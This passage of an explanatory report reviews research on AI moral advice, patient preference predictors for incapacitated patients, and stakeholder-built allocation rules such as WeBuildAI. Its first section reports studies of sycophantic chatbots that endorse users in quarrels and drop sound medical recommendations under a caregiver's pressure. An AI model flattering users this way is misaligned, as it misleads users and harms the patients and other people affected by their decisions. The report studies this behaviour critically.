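where P is the share of answers that called the behaviour acceptable. When nearly everyone agreed, the models matched people well. When people split almost evenly, Δ rose to about 0.34 for OpenAI's models. If exactly half of the people found something acceptable, a gap of that size would mean that the model called it acceptable about 84% of the time, or about 16%. In practice, the models usually settled on "acceptable".

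The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people and models mentioned into 60 groups. The ten most common groups made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. A user with a difficult family problem may therefore hear much about their right to choose and little about other values people would have raised, such as inclusion or a child's welfare. The people in this comparison were Reddit users, whose values don't represent everyone's. Religious values, for example, may be underrepresented. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) quotes John Paul Kimes, a priest and professor at the University of Notre Dame, who argues that AI impoverishes humanity when it excludes religious voices from important conversations.

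People ask for advice mostly when they are unsure, so the dilemmas models handle worst are probably the ones that matter most. Users can't see the problem, because a single answer doesn't show that half of the forum's members would have disagreed with it.

### Effects on what people think

In 2023, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl reported an early experiment in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. They asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five, and it sometimes argued for it and sometimes against. They then showed one of these answers to each of 767 Americans before asking them to judge a trolley problem. Participants' judgements moved towards the advice they had read, even when they knew that it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% thought they would have made the same judgement without the advice.

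That version of ChatGPT is long obsolete, but later work supports the finding that advice sways people's judgements. In the 2025 experiment, advice did so with or without a supporting argument. However, *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. Both results can be true if people give advice without reasons the benefit of the doubt but become suspicious when they see a bad reason.

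Cheng and colleagues studied how sycophancy affects people in a quarrel in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to endorse the user's actions for half of the participants and to disapprove for the rest.

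After the live chats, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the critical one. They were also 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising, a difference of about half a point on a seven-point scale. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas, where willingness to repair fell by 21% and 28%. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

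The agreeable replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may be part of the explanation. If the man's conversation never returns to the colleague, nothing in it prompts him to think about how she felt when she read the email.

Participants also rated the agreeable replies higher in quality and trusted their source more. Many described the chatbot as objective or fair. Telling people whether a reply came from a human or an AI did not significantly change its effect, although they trusted replies less when they thought an AI had written them.

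These experiments had no neutral chatbot and no group that went without advice, so they show that agreement and criticism lead to different attitudes, but not how much of the difference comes from each. The agreeable chatbot may have made people more stubborn, or the critical one may have softened people who were already stubborn.

### Effects on what people do

Maier and colleagues entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 and some with another participant, while a control group had no discussion. The final sample of 572 people included the human advisers.

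Participants much preferred the AI. They rated it 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human advisers, a large difference by the usual conventions in psychology, but also 0.63 standard deviations more sycophantic. The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with about 65 for the human advisers. But average donations were £25.80 after advice from the AI, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The results were about two to six times as likely if advice made no difference as if it made one, which is fairly weak evidence that it made none. The study could have missed a real effect of a few pounds.

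The content of the advice explains part of this. AI and human advisers who named a sum suggested nearly the same amount on average, £36.70 and £35.90 respectively. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 to make the decision itself, with no user involved, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, its suggestions moved towards what the participants had in mind. Testing only the model's own choice would therefore have given a very inaccurate picture of the advice it gives.

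An adviser who agrees with people's plans tends to leave those plans unchanged, however much people like the adviser. Suppose the man at work would not have apologised anyway, and the chatbot agrees with him. He still doesn't apologise, so the chatbot has changed nothing compared with asking nobody. But if a frank friend would have persuaded him to apologise, then asking the chatbot instead of the friend has deprived his colleague of an apology. Studies of the same chatbot can therefore reach different conclusions depending on their comparison groups.

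It also matters that giving up £30 has a real cost, while ticking a box to say "I was in the right" or telling a researcher that one intends to apologise is free. People may have firmer views about their own money than about how to rate their behaviour on a seven-point scale. The subject was also different, since someone deciding on a donation has no grievance to defend and no opponent they will have to see again.

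In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) provide the strongest evidence against the view that sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they were already leaning. They gave 1,500 participants a selection of 30 tasks with real incentives, including investing money, sharing it with a stranger and contributing to a common fund. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then some discussed the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Even so, participants with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after a chat than those who had no chat. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the reverse.

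The researchers think the chatbot moderated users' views because it gave them some new information as well as flattering them. When they instructed it to flatter more, the moderating effect shrank, but the chats still did not polarize users. The effect was about the same for moral and non-moral tasks.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chats | Agreeable or critical chatbot | Stated willingness to repair a real conflict | 10% lower with the agreeable chatbot |
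| Maier and colleagues | AI, human or no advice | Share of a £97 prize given to charity | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Chatbot or no chat | Choices with real incentives in 30 tasks | Opposing sides moved closer by 0.22 standard deviations |

In a task with fixed rules, however, both sides have the same facts, whereas in a quarrel the chatbot has only the user's account and can't add the missing facts about the slides. Conlon and Schwardmann's result is therefore reassuring about decisions where general knowledge helps, but less so about disputes between two people. A better test would randomly assign people with a current conflict to a chatbot, a friend or nobody, follow them for several weeks, and then ask both sides what happened.

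### What designers can change

The content of the replies has to change, because changing their tone is unlikely to help. Cheng and colleagues compared warm, informal replies with neutral, machine-like ones and found no difference in how they affected people's judgements of the quarrel.

A chatbot could ask about the other person's side before giving a verdict. If it asked the man how his colleague would describe the presentation, he might remember the slides. He could still lie, and he may not know what happened before the meeting, but asking takes little effort. The chatbot should not always ask, though. If a woman describes being hit by her husband, a series of questions about his point of view might lead her to doubt herself.

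Showing disagreement would address the gap that Russo and colleagues found. The chatbot could explain that some people would expect him to speak to his colleague privately first, while others think he should respond to a public slight in public, and what each view depends on. Russo and colleagues tried a related method. For each answer, they gave a model randomly drawn sets of values that people often raise on the topic, which brought its judgements 64.3% closer to people's. This simulates a crowd well, but a user who asks once would still get one opinion, chosen partly by chance, so showing several views side by side would be more useful.

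Presenting several views also lets the user choose an excuse. Maier and colleagues cite research showing that people pick whichever definition of fairness suits them, so the man may adopt the view that clears him. The chatbot could reduce this risk by asking which view he would hold if his colleague had sent the email about him.

Declining to give a verdict is reasonable when the answer depends on a fact that nobody in the conversation knows. However, Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval, so a chatbot that declines should make clear that it has not approved anything and name the fact that would settle the matter. It can often still give advice that doesn't depend on that fact. Whatever happened at the presentation, the man could have raised it with his colleague before writing to the whole team, and he can apologise for not doing so without conceding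 anything about the credit.

Training can also reduce sycophancy. Anthropic identified the ways users push back in conversations about relationships and used them to build practice conversations for training. It then tested newer models by making them continue real conversations in which an older model had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. The two models differ in other ways, so Anthropic does not attribute the improvement to this training alone.

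Whether companies have good reason to go further is disputed. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were 13% more willing to return to the agreeable chatbot than to the critical one, which gives a company a motive to keep it agreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann found that extra flattery made their chatbot less enjoyable and less useful to people. They also tested 54 other models and saw no clear rise in sycophancy over time. Users seem to like about as much agreement as they already get. This suggests flattery won't keep growing, but it also gives companies little commercial reason to reduce flattery for the sake of someone outside the conversation.

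### Access and caution

The case for giving people access to AI moral advice depends partly on what other advice they can get. Wits University's *Advisor, confidant and friend (without benefits)* (2026) quotes the psychologist Sumaya Laher, who says that people turn to chatbots because they are accessible, affordable and anonymous. Anonymity matters most to people who expect others to judge them. Friends and relatives are not impartial either. The human advisers in the donation experiment, like the AI, hardly ever challenged anyone openly. A woman whose family thinks she should put up with a violent husband may well get better advice from a chatbot than from her mother. Some people also use AI in addition to human advice, and 22% of those asking Claude for guidance mentioned that they had looked for support elsewhere.

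AI advice calls for caution partly because its users are the ones rating it. When 54% of users call AI more helpful than their friends and family, that is evidence that they were satisfied, and agreement can satisfy people. Nobody polled the partners and colleagues they had asked about. Users may also gain less than they think. A 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues, including researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, found that people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice but that the advice did not improve their well-being. Laher also warns that models built largely on material from the Global North may miss cultural details that matter in countries such as South Africa. Teenagers have had less practice at recognising bad advice, and 12% of US teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or guidance, according to a Pew Research Center finding cited in MIT Sloan Management Review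 Middle East's *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think*.

On this evidence, a general refusal to give moral advice would do more harm than good. It would most hurt people who have nobody else to ask. Most of the evidence of harm also concerns confident verdicts on quarrels based on one person's account. A chatbot can withhold such a verdict and still help the user work out what to say to the other person. More caution makes sense when the user is considering a step that is hard to reverse, such as ending a marriage or reporting a colleague for misconduct. In those cases the chatbot should press harder for the missing facts and encourage the user to talk to somebody who knows both people.

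## Hospital decisions for patients who cannot speak for themselves

Unlike a chatbot user, a father in intensive care who cannot speak for himself can't argue with an AI system's poor advice or ignore it. Like most people, he left no written instructions about his treatment, so the decision passes to his daughter as his surrogate, the person who decides for a patient unable to decide.

In many countries, a person deciding for a patient must use substituted judgement rather than choose whatever they think best. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into a counterfactual question about what the patient would decide now if able to, and a moral claim that the right decision is the one the patient would have made. A preference predictor can help only with the counterfactual question. The main alternative is the best-interests standard, which *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based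 Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes as choosing the option that best promotes the patient's overall well-being.

Surrogates often wrongly predict what a patient would have chosen. A 2006 systematic review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found that they predicted patients' wishes correctly about 68% of the time. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, notes that even close relatives rarely do better. The 68% average also includes some easy cases. The patient's own preference matters most when it is unclear which treatment is medically best. In those cases, surrogates do only slightly better than chance, according to Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*.

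Part of the problem is that surrogates' own values, and their assumptions about life with dementia, seem to influence whether they recommend life-sustaining treatment, according to Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026). Many surrogates also find the responsibility very distressing.

### Three designs for a preference predictor

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler described a population-based predictor in 2014 that uses data from a large survey. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* lists what the survey would record, including people's age, gender, education, religion, health, general attitudes and the treatment they would want in various imagined illnesses. A statistical model then identifies which characteristics go with which preferences. For a patient with characteristics x, it outputs P(a | x), the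 probability that such a person would choose treatment a. The father's doctors might learn that 70% of men like him would refuse a ventilator in his condition, even if the model used nothing he had ever said about ventilators.

The personalised predictor that Earp and colleagues proposed in 2024 could draw on the patient's own words in emails, social media posts, records of earlier treatment decisions and transcripts of conversations with doctors. Developers would fine-tune an existing language model, training it further on this material so that its output reflects the new text. They could give medical records more influence by training on them more times. The model would then estimate which treatment the patient would choose, how certain he would be, and how he would want the decision made, for example how much say his family should have. Earp and colleagues call the result a "digital psychological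 twin".

P4-DT, which its developers described in August 2026, puts dilemmas to patients while they can still answer and uses their answers to predict what they would choose in a new case. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from the National University of Singapore, describes a similar approach. The software takes a person through structured scenarios and records how much weight they give to living longer, comfort, independence and not burdening others, since these priorities can shift from one situation to the next. It then suggests a treatment and shows the values behind the suggestion and any inconsistencies in the person's answers.

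The population-based design requires no input from the patient, so a hospital could use it for a stranger who arrives unconscious. The version built on personal writing requires writing the patient left in digital form and permission to read it. P4-DT requires the patient to have spent time on it while well, and many people who never write instructions for their doctors may never do this either.

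### How accurate the predictors are

The best evidence so far comes from Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, published in *NEJM AI*. They used answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of people over 50, and tried to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in a hospital's electronic records, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. To test the models, the researchers divided the participants into five groups and predicted each group's answers with models trained on the other four.

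The models' accuracy reached 70.6%, only 2.6 percentage points above the usual figure for surrogates, but that figure comes from other studies with different questions. A fairer comparison is with the participants' own partners. All three models outperformed them, including the demographic model, which used no personal details beyond demographics.

However, accuracy figures like these need to be compared with a baseline. If 65% of a population wanted resuscitation, a rule that answered "yes" for everybody would be right 65% of the time without distinguishing between patients. A predictor is useful when it identifies the people who differ from the majority, and an overall accuracy of about 70% doesn't show how often it does so.

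The question was also simpler than the daughter's, because it was only whether to attempt resuscitation after a cardiac arrest. She has to decide whether to continue treatment that has already begun, while the doctors are still unsure how far her father might recover. *Patient preference predictors revisited* uses neurological intensive care to argue that designers have neglected this sort of time pressure and the features of particular settings. A hospital would therefore still have to assess a predictor on its own patients and decisions.

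Language models have reached similar figures. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Tina Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 some of a person's choices between treatments and asked it to predict others. It was right about 70% of the time. In a further experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. This suggests that a handful of questions may be too few, though GPT-4 is an old model and a current one might learn more from each answer.

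P4-DT did better, at 81.7%, but its developers tested it with only 12 pairs of patients and surrogates. Asking each patient more questions doesn't fully make up for this, because one person's answers tend to be related. Suppose each patient had answered five test dilemmas, giving 60 predictions. If the predictions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 70% to 89%. If the model were right on every dilemma for some patients and wrong on every dilemma for the others, the 60 predictions would carry no more information than 12, and the interval would run from about 53%, little better than a coin toss, to 95%. The actual interval would lie somewhere between these two.

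A study this small can show that the method is workable and that patients can get through the dilemmas, and it can reveal mistakes worth investigating. It cannot establish whether P4-DT generally predicts better than surrogates, or whether it fails for people of a particular religion or background, since the sample might include one such person or none. A study with several hundred pairs, in which model and surrogate predict the same patient's answers to the same dilemmas, could settle much of this.

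In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) report even higher agreement, 86.7%, between participants and an AI agent designed for planning future care. This result is encouraging but not directly comparable with the others, because the studies used different questions, and the answers to some questions are harder to predict.

Ahmad argues that wrongly recommending against resuscitation is a worse mistake for a predictor than wrongly recommending it, because the patient dies, whereas the family and doctors can reconsider treatment that has started. The threshold used earlier for misconduct complaints applies here too. If wrongly withholding resuscitation is four times as bad as wrongly attempting it, the system should recommend withholding it only when the probability that the patient would refuse is above 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. Some patients would reject that ratio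 because they fear a long, dependent survival more than an early death. A predictor that asks patients questions in advance could also ask which outcome they fear more.

### The planned test in Seattle

Ahmad is one of the few researchers to have planned a test of an AI surrogate in a hospital. UW Bothell's *Creating digital familial bonds after life* describes him as a research fellow in the surgery department of Harborview Medical Center in Seattle. In October 2025 the project there was still conceptual. Ahmad's paper that month stated that nobody had deployed such systems in clinical practice. It also stated that hospitals should not use them if evidence showed they were unsafe or incompatible with human dignity. As of December 2026, neither he nor the hospital appears to have announced the start of a test.

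Work on the personalised design has also been slower than the debate about it. Earp and colleagues' proposal drew fifteen responses in one journal alone, but in April 2026 they were still working on a detailed prototype of their own, according to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026).

The daughter can already ask a general chatbot, but it may go along with whatever she prefers. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested how models respond when a user favours an inferior option in a medical case. By the fifth turn, the models had changed their recommendation in 15.2% of cases when a caregiver stayed neutral and in 44.7% when a caregiver pressed for the inferior option. The rate was almost the same, 45.3%, when a patient pressed for it. Patients may at least be entitled to make poor choices about their own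 bodies, but caregivers are choosing for somebody else.

### When the question is what is right

*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier et al., 2022) presents METHAD, a program that resembles these systems but is designed to recommend what the doctors ought to do. A user enters the facts of a case, including the prognosis and what the patient wants. The program represents these facts as a network in which each factor strengthens or weakens others, in line with the principles of respecting autonomy, doing good and avoiding harm. It learns the strength of the connections from cases that ethicists have judged, and returns a number showing how strongly it recommends the treatment.

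The two kinds of system can give different answers without either being wrong. Suppose the father would have wanted every possible treatment, including one that his doctors believe would only prolong his pain. A predictor should report that he would want it, but METHAD might advise against it, and some ethicists would agree with that advice.

Preference predictors and METHAD therefore need different tests. A preference predictor is a descriptive system that covers one patient, so its predictions should be compared with that patient's own answers, even if every ethicist on the committee thinks those answers foolish. Testing METHAD against patients' answers would penalise it for doing its job. Comparing it with ethicists' verdicts is more sensible, but, as with Delphi's score, this measures only agreement. To measure more than agreement, a tester would have to assess METHAD's moral competence.

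*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that language models tended to put the equal distribution of resources ahead of benefit to the patient. The paper notes that this finding describes the models' preferences without showing whether they are appropriate, and that clinical ethicists still need to judge the same cases. The tendency might be defensible in a system that advises an ethics committee, but in one that predicts what a patient would want, it would clearly be an error unless the patient shared it.

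### Whether a prediction can respect autonomy

Some philosophers object that a population-based predictor uses the wrong kind of evidence. If the father's doctors stop treatment because most men of his age and education would refuse it, they are following the wishes of men like him, but he may have had his own reasons that the survey never recorded. On a strong version of this view, a decision made for him should rest only on considerations he would have taken into account himself.

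Survey data can also reflect unfair treatment. Ahmad points out that Black patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust and partly because of cultural differences. A model that learned from such orders would treat the effects of mistrust as a preference, but forcing it to recommend equal rates would override genuine differences. Ahmad recognises this danger but also suggests auditing to check that gaps between groups are below 5%, a target that an accurate predictor could fail.

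Earp and colleagues designed the personalised version largely to meet the objection about evidence. They also reply to the complaint that a machine cannot appreciate a person's reasons. If the daughter remembers her father saying that he would never want to live on a ventilator, but does not know why, most doctors would still take her report seriously. It would therefore be a double standard to require software to understand his reasons.

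This reply works well against the complaint about understanding, but the philosopher Marco Annoni raises a more fundamental objection. He argues that autonomy consists in making one's own decisions, so correctly guessing what somebody would have decided does not respect it. An old email about ventilators shows an attitude but is not an instruction to a doctor. If Annoni is right, however, the daughter's best guess doesn't respect her father's autonomy either, and somebody still has to decide. Being guided by what he cared about may be the most that anyone can do for him, and it seems better than ignoring his views.

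Patients may also care how others work out their preferences. A man might be content for a predictor to use his medical records but hate it using his messages to his wife. Earp and colleagues would make the system voluntary and let people choose what data it uses. Several critics would rather spend the effort on getting people to write treatment instructions, since someone who can be asked for consent can also be asked about treatment.

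One suggestion is to combine the two by having a predictor draft a set of instructions while the person is well, which the person could then correct and sign. Signing the document would be the kind of act of choice that Annoni wants. The predictor would then be needed only for situations the document doesn't cover, although written instructions often miss the situation that arises.

### Patients who never recover

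Nobody can ask an unconscious patient whether a prediction of his wishes is right, and if doctors act on a prediction that he would refuse treatment, he will probably die. Earp and colleagues note that even patients who recover may give a different answer from the one they would have given before they fell ill, because illness can change people.

One proposal is to compare methods with one another instead of waiting for certainty. Researchers can give imagined cases to people who can answer, and see whether a relative's guess or a predictor's comes closer to their answers. They can also study people who are about to lose the ability to decide, predicting their choices from earlier data alone and checking the predictions against what those people say shortly before they lose it.

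Comparing a predictor with a surrogate is a reasonable way to choose between them, since the same uncertainty affects both, but the comparison may still be biased towards the predictor. Starke and colleagues, for example, trained and tested their models on survey answers, so the models only had to predict what people say in a survey. A partner might know that someone who tells an interviewer "no resuscitation" has always wanted to be kept alive when actually ill. Using that knowledge would lower the partner's score in the test, even though it might save the patient's life in hospital.

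Preferences also change during an illness. Ahmad warns of a "frozen self", in which a system presents outdated values as current ones. A surrogate can make the same mistake, but a daughter may have noticed her father changing his mind in his last weeks at home. P4-DT would detect that change only if somebody repeated the dilemmas with him.

### Unhelpful or unnecessary

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that predictors trained on a patient's writing fail whatever that writing contains. If it includes clear evidence of what the patient wanted, the family can read it themselves, and a model only strips away when, where and to whom the patient said it. If it doesn't, the model falls back on patterns from its general training, so it does what the population-based predictor does while appearing personal. A family may find it very hard to doubt an answer given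 in their father's own style of speech.

Marchegiani gives the example of Alice, who is unconscious and severely injured after a car crash. For most of her life she belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and her messages often repeat that view. Recently she told a close friend that she had doubts, while continuing to reassure her family. A model that learns from word patterns will probably reproduce the view she expressed most often, even though her doubts may be better evidence of what she now believes.

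Marchegiani would replace the predictor with a search tool that finds relevant statements and shows them word for word with their dates and sources. The family and doctors would then weigh them. This would make errors easier to spot but also expose more private material, including messages from people who never agreed to share them.

The argument is strongest against a model that gives a bare answer, but it leaves out intermediate cases. A patient may never have mentioned life support but still have left dozens of weak clues, such as turning down one painful treatment after another to spend more time at home. No single quotation would settle the question, but a statistical model might combine these clues better than a tired relative. P4-DT also avoids part of the dilemma, because the patient's answers are relevant even if they do not cover the exact situation that later arises. Reading them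 is useful, but somebody still has to work out what they imply for a new case, and surrogates' record suggests that this is difficult.

A search tool also makes judgements, because it has to interpret quotations to sort them under "for" and "against". Marchegiani's sample results for Alice list her registration as an organ donor among the signs that she might refuse life support, and a remark about the importance of her faith among the signs that she might want it. But many donors would want every chance of survival, and religious people disagree about when treatment should stop.

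Earp and colleagues cite a study in which a model given interview transcripts predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy. Marchegiani replies that those transcripts fit in the model's prompt, but years of emails would not and would have to be used for fine-tuning instead. Models can now read more text at once, so this limit is less restrictive. A system could retrieve the relevant passages, show them with their dates, and estimate what they imply as a separate step. An experiment could test Marchegiani's view that the estimate is unnecessary by giving some surrogates only the passages and others the passages plus the estimate, then comparing how well each group predicts patients' answers.

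### Patients with no family

A predictor can help most when nobody knows the patient. The people NUS hopes to help include those growing old alone. Without a relative, the decision may fall to doctors or a court-appointed guardian. Even a modestly accurate predictor could improve on the judgement of a guardian who has never met the patient. Researchers quoted in the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Court-appointed medical guardian study reveals role in care* urge adults to name a decision-maker in writing, especially in states such as Michigan, where no law automatically gives the role to a relative.

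Patients with no visitors have the least protection from a predictor's mistakes, because nobody who knows them is there to correct it. If a predictor wrongly predicts that a father would want to die, his daughter can tell the doctors that he had just booked a holiday and was looking forward to it. The data on patients with no visitors may also be worse, since Ahmad notes that medical records often contain little about the preferences of marginalised patients.

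Giving isolated patients someone who can object to a prediction is better than refusing to use predictors for them, which would leave them with a stranger's guess. In England, the law already provides an independent advocate for many patients who face serious medical treatment and have no friends or family to consult. The advocate could see the prediction and its evidence, look for anything that contradicts it, and ask for a second opinion. This would cost money, so a hospital might save less from the software than it had hoped.

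### Predictions as evidence about best interests

In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose using AI predictions of patients' preferences to improve best-interests decisions. Under English law, for instance, whoever decides for an adult must consider that person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, but these alone do not determine the decision. A prediction would be one piece of evidence alongside the prognosis, the pain treatment would cause and whatever the patient can still express.

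This weakens the autonomy objection, because nobody using the prediction has to pretend that the patient made a choice. It also makes errors less dangerous, provided that the people deciding weigh the other evidence. However, doctors have more freedom to discount a prediction they dislike, even if it is correct. Researchers would also need a different test, of whether doctors and families make better decisions with the prediction than without it. An accurate predictor might fail that test if they gave it too much weight.

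### Who gains and who loses

| Person affected | Possible gain | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| The patient | Treatment closer to what they wanted | Their life, or weeks of unwanted treatment, if the prediction is wrong |
| A surrogate who dreads the decision | Less responsibility and perhaps less guilt | More distress if the prediction contradicts what they chose |
| A surrogate who wants to decide | Evidence to support their own view | Influence over the decision |
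| Other relatives | A way to settle a family dispute | A weaker position if the prediction favours the other side |
| Doctors and nurses | Help when nobody knows the patient | Pressure to follow an output they can't check |
| People who wrote to the patient | None | The privacy of their messages |

Surrogates have the most mixed interests. Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022) sum up surrogates' attitude in the subtitle of *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, which calls the predictors a good idea, "but I Should Decide How They Are Used". Some surrogates would decline a prediction because they feel sure of what the patient wants. That confidence spares them a good deal of stress, but it is weak evidence that they are right, since people who have known a patient for decades are often mistaken.

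Patients may care less about keeping the decision in the family than their relatives expect. Earp and colleagues cite research in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning how often surrogates are wrong. Other patients mainly want to spare their families the burden of deciding. Cultures differ on this, and where families normally decide together, a system that outputs one person's preference may not address the question the family is trying to answer.

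Earp and colleagues intend their predictor to help surrogates, and where the law gives relatives authority, they would let the relatives decide how to use it. However, Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* describes a family who believe their mother would not have wanted to go on as she is, while a predictor indicates the opposite. Courts have tended to put substituted judgement ahead of best interests, so the medical team might feel bound to follow the prediction. It could help if the hospital asked the family for their view and their reasons before anyone saw the output, much as a judge can write a judgment before consulting software.

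## Turning stakeholders' choices into an allocation rule

A preference predictor estimates what one patient would want. That doesn't settle which of two patients should get a kidney they both need, because both usually want it. Somebody has to decide how much age, urgency or waiting time should count, and people disagree about that. One approach is to have many people choose between imaginary patients and build a rule from their choices.

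Learning people's values in this way is called preference elicitation. Researchers usually start by finding out which features of a case people consider relevant. They show each person pairs of cases that differ in those features and fit a model to that person's choices. They then use an aggregation rule to combine the models, and apply the combined model to real or simulated cases. Finally, they take it back to the people they consulted, who may object or revise their answers.

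### From choices to weights

Suppose the relevant features are a patient's age, heavy drinking and the number of people who depend on the patient. A simple model combines them into a score:

u = −0.04a − 0.8h + 0.3d

Here a is age in years, h is 1 for a heavy drinker and 0 for anyone else, and d is the number of dependants. The weights are invented and represent one person's priorities. The probability that this person would choose patient i over patient j is

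P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(uⱼ − uᵢ))

This is the logistic form of the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest that the higher-scoring patient usually wins. To estimate the weights, a computer searches for the values that make the person's choices most probable.

A 30-year-old heavy drinker without dependants scores −1.2 − 0.8 = −2.0. A 50-year-old non-drinker with two dependants scores −2.0 + 0.6 = −1.4. The gap is 0.6, so the person would choose the 30-year-old with a probability of 1/(1 + exp(0.6)), or about 0.35.

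The weights imply trade-offs that the person may never have thought about. Heavy drinking counts against a patient as much as being 20 years older (0.8/0.04), and each dependant offsets seven and a half years of age. Showing people these figures is a useful check, because anyone who disagrees with them can say so before the model affects anyone.

In a model of one person, the figure of 0.35 means that she leans towards the older patient but might choose the younger one in another pair with the same gap. In a model fitted to many people's choices, it could instead mean that 35% of them firmly prefer the younger patient. An allocation rule usually ignores this difference and gives the kidney to the higher-scoring patient every time.

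### Combining people's rankings

Once each person has a model, the models can rank any set of options. Suppose nine people's models rank three patients as follows.

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 3 | Y | Z | X |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

Under plurality voting, which counts only first choices, X wins with four votes. The Borda rule gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third, so Y wins with 12 points, against 8 for X and 7 for Z. The same rankings therefore give the kidney to a different patient depending on the voting rule.

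The case for Y is fairly strong here, because five of the nine people rank X last and Y would beat either of the others in a straight vote. But the Borda rule has its own weakness, because adding a patient to the list can change which of the existing patients wins. Suppose three people prefer X to Y and two prefer Y to X, so X wins by 3 points to 2. A third patient then joins the list, and the first three people rank the newcomer last while the other two place the newcomer between Y and X. Y now wins by 7 points to 6, although nobody has changed their opinion of X and Y and nobody ranked the newcomer first.

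Instead of holding a vote, researchers could average everyone's weights, but that can produce a rule nobody wants. If half of the participants want to favour large food banks and the other half want to favour small ones equally strongly, the average weight for size is zero, so the rule ignores size. Researchers can't prove mathematically which method is fair to the people affected, so choosing one is a moral choice.

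### Distributing donated food

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) made the fullest attempt to carry out all these steps. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food from shops and caterers. Its dispatchers choose an organisation, such as a food pantry or shelter, to receive each donation, and volunteers deliver it. On a busy day one dispatcher might handle over 100 donations. About 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the food, often because dispatchers chose whatever was convenient.

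Sending food to needier areas could mean longer drives for volunteers, so the researchers asked the people involved how to balance need against distance. They built 23 models, three for the charity's staff, eight for people from recipient organisations, six for volunteers (including one for a couple who took part together) and six for donors. The models' features came from earlier interviews and included travel time, local poverty, the number of people an organisation served and how recently it had received food. The researchers left out each organisation's type and address in case these led participants to guess the race or age of its clients.

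Each participant first saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose one from each pair. The researchers then fitted weights to these choices using a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that how people value an option follows a normal distribution. Participants who continued also wrote their own scoring rules, and the researchers showed them where these rules disagreed with the fitted model. Of the 15 people who compared both, ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rules.

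The two methods sometimes brought out different values in the same person. One staff member gave more weight to poverty and income when she wrote rules, but comparing pairs made her think about daily operations and favour short journeys. She chose the fitted model because she found it more realistic. A man from a recipient organisation preferred his written rules because he thought policy should come from principles and did not trust his own case-by-case choices. His rules matched only 76% of his new answers, compared with 90% for the fitted model, so a researcher who automatically kept the more accurate model would have overruled him.

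For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. Almost all participants thought some groups should have more say than others. The average of their proposals gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Because so few staff took part, each had about 15 votes out of 100, while each recipient organisation had 3.

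Lee and colleagues tested the combined rule on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 when one gets them all.

| | Dispatchers' decisions | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
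| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

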